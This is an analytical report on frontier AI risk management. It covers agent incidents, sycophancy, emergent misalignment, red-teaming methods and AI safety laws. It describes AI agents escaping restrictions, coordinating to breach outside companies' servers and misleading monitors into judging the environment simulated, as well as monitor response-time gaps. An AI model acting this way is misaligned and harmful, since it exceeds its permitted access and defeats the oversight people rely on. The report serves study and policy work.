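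According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed broader questions for such investigations, including whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both. The report is strong evidence that agents coordinated on a large scale, but with those questions excluded, it doesn't establish why the models had this tendency or how much further they might have gone.

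### Which category would have included it

OpenAI's tracked category for cybersecurity comes closest to covering this incident. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test when it began, and high scores on such tests would have indicated that they could break into a company's servers. But the scores measure skill against an assigned target, not whether an agent will attack a company that nobody mentioned.

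OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists two research categories that fit the behaviour better, "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards". Like OpenAI's other research categories, they have no capability thresholds, and neither name refers to groups. Shanghai AI Laboratory had dropped its category for collusion between AI systems five months before the incident.

Existing categories covered the ability to carry out the break-in and, less firmly, the evasion of controls. None of OpenAI's categories covered hundreds of agents recruiting one another. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra includes a check on how the model responds to unexpected messages from other agents. That check is directly relevant, but one agent's reply to one strange message is a much narrower test than running a thousand agents for several days.

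### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the largest of several incidents. In the four incidents described earlier, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. A wire report in EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* says that Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions affecting outside organisations, including some US government websites, and that this led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

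Agents have also improvised message boards outside OpenAI's July run. Researchers told METR that the models involved in that run had tended to create them since at least May. METR also points to reports of such boards among other companies' agents, citing a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published the total number of comparable runs. Most of them also happened during cyber evaluations, in which testers ask agents to attack computer systems and often switch off safeguards. An agent that answers hotel guests' questions has far less opportunity to do this kind of damage. Still, the agents in these evaluations acted on real computers, and the affected companies had not agreed to take part.

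### Why release-time reports miss training and internal use

A system card describes a model at release. By then the model may have spent months acting as an agent in training and evaluations. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to have a system card, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

Internal use is also extensive. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's staff had moved from chatbots to agents by June, though the figures all come from OpenAI. Staff can give agents access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. An outside customer's agent would rarely have access to so many systems that affect the safety of the next model.

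Many safety frameworks promise tests outside the release window, and METR gives evaluations during training and after deployment as examples. But a test at a fixed checkpoint measures only what the model can do at that point. Agents in a training run can cause harm between checkpoints if they can reach the internet, so the developer has to monitor the run as well as test the model.

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is a good argument for limited internal use before release. Staff noticed the failures because few people had access and OpenAI was monitoring them. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and replayed some of the situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The replay used a small set of cases that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker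 evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure. Limited internal use also works only if the first users' agents can't do much damage, and the GitHub incident casts some doubt on that.

### What OpenAI had changed by November 2026

OpenAI's first changes after the July attack were stoppages. It paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then assessed them individually before letting them resume. In August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.)

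OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, its staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the concern arose. The earlier model had taken about that long to get out of its restrictions.

A second incident tested the new system in September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. EdexLive dates the incident to 2 September and IT之家 to 20 September. The later date fits the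 11-day halt better, since OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its new monitoring switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system with that attack in mind. The September result is better evidence because the incident was new and live, although monitoring only detected that escape and didn't prevent it.

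At the end of September, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training. They recommended tamper-proof storage of transcripts, which addresses one of the problems in the July investigation. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

In November, OpenAI announced a system that can stop research jobs across its infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that runs an agent must now have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to proceed. The 35 seconds don't include the time before a person or monitoring system decides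 to stop the job, which could account for most of the delay in an incident like July's.

OpenAI's account of 18 November organises these measures into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and repeatedly has its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and most other deployments. These measures fill much of the gap that release-time testing leaves, and the tests of contact between isolated agents directly target what went wrong in July.

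This is still OpenAI's account of its own controls. Outsiders began to examine some of them in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with the four organisations mentioned earlier. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

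Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The difference matters most for internal use, because an assessor who has to request each set of records must already suspect what is in them to know to ask.

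## Risks that nobody listed in advance

A developer has to know what to look for before it can write a test, just as an assessor who has to request records must know what to ask for. If a harm is missing from the developer's list, the whole report can be accurate and readers will still get no warning of that harm.

### Three kinds of surprise

Some harms are of a new kind. Users of an AI companion service described withdrawal symptoms during an outage, which comes close to a new kind of harm because no tester could have listed it before such companions existed.

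Other surprises are familiar harms caused in new ways. Criminals have broken into company servers for decades, but the intruders at Hugging Face were hundreds of AI agents from another company's evaluation.

A developer may also leave a known harm untested because it underestimates how likely or severe the harm is.

These surprises need different remedies. Somebody has to notice and describe a new harm before anyone can build a test for it. For a new route to a known harm, the developer can often reuse an existing test under more varied conditions. An underrated harm is already known, so the company needs a way to change its priorities in response to an employee's doubts or weak evidence.

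Almost no harm is new if we describe it broadly enough, so it helps to compare each surprise with what the developer had already written down. By that standard, the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cyber evaluations were mostly a known harm that Anthropic had underrated. Anthropic attributes them to recklessness and biased reasoning, and had reported milder forms of both in earlier system cards. It says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.

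Few well-documented surprises involve a new kind of harm. This is only weak evidence that new kinds of harm are rare, because people are slower to recognise and report a harm that has no name.

### The agreeable GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this did them no good. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

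OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model update passed review. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tested for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and decided to launch.

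The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also used such ratings to judge A/B tests, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

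OpenAI already knew about the harm. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, the company's written guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. The combination of training changes that led to the harm was new, but OpenAI's mistake was mainly to underrate the harm.

OpenAI found the problem within two days by monitoring early use. It changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

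A sycophancy test should catch a repeat of this episode. OpenAI's commitment to block a launch on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B results look good, is the more general improvement because testers can be uneasy about a fault that no test covers. The commitment may be hard to keep. If testers felt uneasy about 20 updates and only 4 were harmful, blocking all 20 would hold back 16 harmless ones. OpenAI could instead treat the testers' unease as a reason to investigate before it decides, which would be less disruptive than a block and might have been enough in April 2025.

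### Emergent misalignment

Later in training, developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Training on matched control data did not have this effect.

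Narrow training can produce bad behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers already tested whether models give violent advice, but few would have thought that flawed code in the training data was a reason to run those tests.

OpenAI researchers soon found the same effect with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the corresponding good advice did not. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers.

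A single test can miss misalignment. In one side experiment, researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, even though it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Developers might therefore get an earlier warning from a model's internal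 activity than from its answers. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for, and they acknowledge that finding an unknown one would be harder.

Later work has confirmed the basic effect and complicated the details:

| Study | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* | Strengthened individual features in four open-weight models | Up to 62% misaligned answers from models that had been aligned |
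| Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage* | Fine-tuned one Qwen model on bad, good and then bad financial advice | They reproduced the effect, but its apparent quick cure depended largely on the length of the answers |
| Domingues and colleagues | Fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour | Models with similar overall scores behaved badly in very different ways |

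Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similarly quick recovery after about 40 examples of good advice, and the model then resisted further bad training. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. A developer that plans to repair a model with a little clean data should check that the repair doesn't depend on an accidental feature of the data, such as answer length.

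There is no agreed safe level of bad training data. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Liu and colleagues found that 1% to 5% bad data was enough to make models dishonest in other areas, but they measured a different behaviour, which may explain much of the difference. They added this experiment to Shanghai AI Laboratory's recurring report in February 2026, so the report included this previously unlisted risk within about a year of its discovery.

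### Red teaming without a list

Ordinary red teaming targets a harm the developer has specified. In open-ended red teaming, the organisers give people a working system, tell them little about what to look for, and record whatever goes wrong. Staff then sort the failures and decide which deserve a permanent test.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an exercise of this kind, intended to find "unknown unknowns". The researchers set up AI agents with memory, tools and email in a live laboratory environment, and told the agents to introduce themselves to other lab members. They then invited colleagues and collaborators to probe the agents and try to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. The paper reports that the agents quickly developed security weaknesses when people could interact with them freely.

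Twenty AI researchers are good at finding technical weaknesses, but they are unlikely to behave like members of the public such as a lonely teenager or a man in debt. Two weeks is also too short to reveal a harm that develops over months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, and that failures among several interacting agents are especially hard to demonstrate in a laboratory.

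### Automated auditing

A developer can also use models to search for unlisted risks. One model invents a situation, the model under test responds, and a third model judges whether the response was harmful. The results then guide the choice of the next situation. *CART* (2026) tests such a system and reports that it found more failures than replaying a fixed list of prompts did, for every model the researchers could compare. The difference was largest for agents, which may fail in a tool call instead of the final answer.

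The number of failures found depends heavily on the search method. *X-AgentRed* (2026) compares three automated methods on the same four agents. Its new method found 192 harmful scenarios, an older one called STAC found 105, and another called TRACE found 27. A developer that had used only TRACE might have concluded that its agents were fairly safe. The new method's inventors ran this comparison, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere, but a sevenfold difference is a good reason not to treat any single count as a measure of danger.

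Automated audits can miss a harm because the judge model doesn't recognise it. A judge without instructions about sycophancy might have scored the April 2025 update highly for warmth. The model under test can also mislead the judge. When Anthropic replayed the main cases from its four incidents through new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the most serious case because Claude Mythos 5 had convinced them that its surroundings were simulated.

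An audit can also miss a behaviour because nobody tests the situation that produces it. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it later simulated one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. More tests of other situations would not have revealed this behaviour.

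### Learning from real use

Real use includes situations that testers would never invent, but reading customers' conversations invades their privacy. A developer can reduce the intrusion by having a model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Similar summaries are then grouped, and small groups are discarded because they might point to particular people. Staff read descriptions of the remaining groups and look for anything unexpected.

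Discarding small groups of conversations protects privacy but can hide new harms. Suppose a developer analyses a million conversations and discards any group with fewer than 1,000. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would produce a group of about 100, so staff would not see it. A minimum of 50 would keep the group but make it easier to identify users.

Developers can search on this scale. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, drawn largely from its own testing and training, where customers' privacy is less of a concern. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about unauthorised internet access, but it is little evidence about harms that leave no web address in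 a transcript.

Monitoring also finds problems only after people start using the model. OpenAI caught the sycophancy problem quickly, but only after it had released the update to everyone. Developers cannot monitor downloaded models, such as the open biological tools described earlier.

### Incident databases and forecasts

The operators of incident databases collect news and other reports of incidents from many companies, classify each one, and look for clusters or for cases that fit no existing category. This can reveal a pattern that no single developer would see.

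AI incident databases can include events in which nobody was hurt. For example, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes an experiment in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap on a research task and also found ways to cheat. The result may be worth recording as a hazard, but anyone counting entries would have to separate such experiments from cases in which somebody was hurt. Databases also miss harms that nobody reports, including those that victims don't connect with AI.

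Expert forecasting can begin before any harm occurs. Organisers ask experts separately which harms they expect, so that one confident person doesn't decide what goes on the list. They combine the answers, ask for a probability and a date for each harm, and let the experts revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons. They can check later how accurate the forecasts were. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic consulted expert forecasters when it chose its priorities under an earlier policy, and that Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes.

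Forecasts are most useful for underrated harms. Suppose experts list 50 harms and correctly give each a 2% chance of occurring in the next year. If the harms are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even though a developer could dismiss each one as unlikely.

Forecasters can't give a probability to a harm that none of them has imagined. Companies can also leave out a risk they have already considered. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic left persuasion out of its earlier commitments after experts advised that it was not yet well enough understood.

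### How much remains unseen

Testers can estimate how often a failure might occur even if they have never seen it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, meaning tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. In 100 million similar conversations, that would mean 100,000 failures. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, testers would need 3 million clean tests.

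The bound covers only failures that the tests would have detected. In April 2025, 3,000 flattering answers could have counted as 3,000 clean tests if the tests did not check for flattery. An unlisted harm lies outside the tested share in the clean-report formula given earlier, so more testing of the listed harms would not reveal it.

A second estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the failures that testers have already found. If they have recorded 500 failures, and 25 of those are of types seen only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that 25/500, or about 5%, of further failures will be of a new type.

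This works because the next failure testers find can be treated much like one removed at random from the 500. The removed failure's type would be missing from the other 499 only if it was one of the 25, which happens 5% of the time, so the next failure has about a 5% chance of being a new type.

The estimated share of future failures that will be of new types depends on how finely the testers sort failures. If they group advice to stop taking medicine with advice to quit a job as "bad advice", they will have fewer types seen only once, and the estimate will fall even though the model is no safer. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the new types will be. If they make up a twentieth of future failures, they could all be trivial or include the worst failure yet.

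Both estimates assume that real use resembles testing, and it often doesn't. Users hold longer conversations, connect new tools and return with the same problem for months. Attackers change their methods when one fails. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and Anthropic acknowledges that simulated deployments never perfectly copy real ones. Tests may also not be independent of each other, since 3,000 rewordings of one prompt give much less information than 3,000 different prompts.

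A small difference between testing and use can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose 1% of real conversations involve a situation that the testers never tried, and the model fails in half of them. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%, or 500,000 failures in 100 million conversations. That rate is five times the upper bound from 3,000 tests with no failures, and 3 million tests of the same kind would not have revealed it.

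### What developers promise to look for

Few developers have committed in writing to search for new risk domains. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies they studied 0% for this and the other three no more than 10%, which on their scale means a company barely acknowledges the practice. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". OpenAI went further in an early version of its framework, which included a dedicated workstream for adding new risk categories. OpenAI also acknowledged there that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

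The Future of Life Institute judged several of the same frameworks more generously. It credited OpenAI and Anthropic with adversarial testing and with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and noted that Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other domains. Bug bounties mostly reveal new routes to harms that a company already worries about, so they are weak evidence that it is searching for new domains of risk. Meta's workshops are better evidence, because Meta says it will design new assessments if the experts identify new outcomes, so its near-zero score from SaferAI looks harsh.

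Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may underrate companies that do more than their frameworks promise, and some developers appear to do so. OpenAI said in 2025 that its red teaming of frontier models and risky new products was partly meant to uncover new risks. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but SaferAI gave the company no credit for it because outsiders couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. The scores are therefore poor evidence that developers never look for risks they haven't listed.

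But the GPT-4o episode shows why a written commitment matters even when a company does look for unlisted risks. OpenAI had experts trying the model without a fixed list of things to check, and some of them noticed that something was wrong, but the company had no rule for what to do when their impressions conflicted with the quantitative results. A company can also easily drop informal searches when a release is late, and nobody outside it would know.

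The methods are also still immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse this way, and adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This is a fair reason not to demand that developers find every new risk, but they could still promise to set aside time for open-ended testing and to name someone who can delay a release over an unexplained result. They could also publish how many types of failure they have recorded and how many they have seen only once, so that outsiders could make the Good–Turing estimate.

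## What the gaps mean for laws and release decisions

A threshold can delay a release only if somebody measures the danger it refers to. Under Meta's framework of July 2025, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, Meta would not release a model it rated "high" and would stop developing one it rated "critical". But Meta gave these ratings only for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. Testing doesn't guarantee action either. The institute found that xAI had not tied its numerical limits to any particular safeguard, so a model could exceed a limit without triggering a predefined response.

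### One harm on its way to release

Suppose a developer adds photo editing to a popular chatbot, and the feature will undress people in photos when users ask. The developer's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

The testing team plans its tests around the framework's three domains, and the results fall below every threshold. The release committee receives a page with three ratings. Nothing on the page shows that edited photographs of real people were not tested, so nobody asks about them.

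A separate team that checks for prohibited content may have noticed the problem. If it found that 3% of requests for such a picture succeed, the committee would have no threshold for judging whether that is too high before Thursday's launch. The committee could delay the launch, but the framework wouldn't require it to.

After the launch, the developer monitors for questions about pathogens and malware. Most of the people in the photographs aren't users, so their distress doesn't show up in user ratings. Some complain to the police or to the social network where they found the pictures. When staff review the framework a year later, they find nothing about images in the company's record of serious incidents, which makes the risk look small, so they leave the list as it is.

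Nobody in this story hides a result or breaks the framework's rules. The harm can still grow quickly, as it did with xAI's Grok.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and following it doesn't prove that a developer complies with the Act.

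Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks the model could pose, drawing on examples such as harm to public mental health or the environment, discrimination, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. They then decide which of these count as systemic.

A signatory can exclude a harm at that point. A systemic risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Editing a photograph to undress someone doesn't require such capabilities, since much weaker image generators can do it. A signatory could therefore conclude in good faith that this harm isn't systemic and leave it untested. Its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, would still have to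 describe how it identified risks, so the regulator could challenge the reasoning.

The code requires tests "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", and the developer judges which modalities are relevant. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing risks the developer has already identified, so testers could meet this requirement without searching for new domains. The code is more demanding about agents. Testers must match the tools and scaffolding the developer expects the model to have in use, and the code lists collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk.

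A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing a margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. It must also define measurable capability tiers for the four named risks. Mass manipulation is one of them, so a company must set a threshold for it even if the company's own tracked categories leave it out.

### California, New York and Illinois

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such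 as murder, extortion or theft. In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin contrasts these dangers with more immediate ones, such as bias and misinformation, which the law does not focus on.

A cyberattack that a criminal directs closely may fall outside the definition, because a human oversees the conduct. Information about a biological weapon doesn't count if people can find substantially similar information somewhere other than an AI model. An unsupervised model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion could qualify if a court treated the fraud as one incident, because the definition includes theft by false pretence. Persuading millions of people to change their votes would not qualify, because it isn't one of the listed acts.

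SB 53 is stronger on internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of a model, including the risk that it gets around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only their staff use, because the law requires one only when they make a model available to others. The report must list the kinds of output a model produces, but the developer doesn't have to test each one.

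The law lets developers choose their tests, but they must follow their own frameworks and avoid materially false or misleading statements. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks gives their promises legal force, which is valuable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, makes the same trade-off. It copies California's definition of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's page for it (2026).

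The two states differ in how they can revise their laws. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the list of dangers. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general make rules, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). In New York, the office that administers the act can recommend any change to it in annual reports from 2028, so it could propose adding manipulation to the dangers the act covers.

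Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Akerman explains that the auditors verify compliance with the developer's own policies. An auditor could therefore confirm that the hypothetical developer ran every test it had promised without considering the photo editor. The law also prevents local governments in Illinois from regulating AI, so a city couldn't close the gap itself.

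The table is current as of December 2026. The Illinois column also draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) for dates and on Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) for reporting duties.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
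| Biological weapon | Developer must assess it | Covered above the harm threshold | As in California | As in California |
| Mass manipulation | Developer must assess it | Not covered as such | As in California | As in California |
| Sexualised images of real people | Developer must consider them, but may exclude them | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Internal use | Assessment throughout the model's life | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state |
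| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent tests, with exceptions | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Annual audit of compliance |

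A biological weapon is the only one of the three harms that developers must address under all four. Even for biological weapons, the American laws would allow a weak test if the developer described it truthfully.

### Which other laws apply

The frontier laws don't replace other legal duties, as the RAISE Act explicitly states. Sexualised images of real people are the clearest example of a harm that other laws cover. The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content. An amendment to the AI Act also added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (The National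 Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

These laws may be a better response to the images than another chapter in a risk report. Requiring platforms to remove the images helps victims directly, and a ban gives developers a strong reason to test their image editors. But the American law applies once somebody has published an image, and neither it nor the Digital Services Act requires developers to publish the results of their pre-release tests.

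Existing law offers less protection against manipulation. The AI Act prohibits systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. American consumer law covers deceptive selling, but free-speech protections make political persuasion much harder to regulate. Unless a more specific election law applies, an American voter therefore has little legal protection from a model that persistently generates arguments for one side.

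### How California is carrying out its law

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how California should implement SB 53. They describe a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify their claims.

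Singer and colleagues identify several choices that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Of these, the level of detail matters most for showing what companies leave untested. Readers will be able to see which modalities and set-ups are missing if officials expect a framework to name the ones a company tests. With only a general description, a chat-only test and a month-long trial of agents could look much the same. Requiring more detail would not add any harms to the law's definition.

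The study also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a considerable qualification, since the "verify" half of the approach depends on both. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint a year earlier in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in egregious cases.

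Since finishing their work on the study, one contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. The moves don't discredit the study, but they show that few people have the expertise to do the verifying and that the companies also want to hire many of them.

No regulator appears to have published a finding on whether a particular developer's risk report was adequate. California's first official report on incidents is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The AI Office receives European model reports almost entirely unredacted, but the code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce a risk. So a regulator could reject a report without the public learning which test was missing.

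### Saying what nobody tested

The easiest remedy is a published list of what the developer did not test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) comes close. In an older version, the imaginary developer promises to state in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. For the photo editor, an entry might read, "Edited photographs of real people: not tested, because we have no suitable test yet." That entry would have brought the question to the release committee's attention, and a journalist or legislator could have asked about it too.

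A precise list of untested harms could also show an attacker where the safeguards are weakest. A cautious company would probably prefer to be vague, but that would make the list useless. California's rule on redactions is a workable compromise. A developer may remove sensitive details from a published document, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule could apply to the list. Legislators would still have to limit the list to plausible harms, because a developer could otherwise hide the photo editor among 500 trivial entries.

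### Required minimum domains

A law can also require every developer to assess certain domains, so that no company gains an advantage by leaving one out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that without common minimum thresholds, competition could drag standards down, and that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or check whether a model has crossed one. It proposes deriving common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm, and for automated AI research from the observed speed of AI progress. A threshold for manipulation could in principle also be based on expected harm, but nobody has good estimates of that harm.

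Mandatory lists can easily become checklists. METR's example framework already lists the code's four risks and has placeholders for the rest. METR warns that it does not believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, but a company in a hurry could fill in the blanks and stop there. Legislators can reduce this danger by pairing the list with a duty to look beyond it, as the code does. They would also need officials willing to question a developer that looks further and always reports finding nothing.

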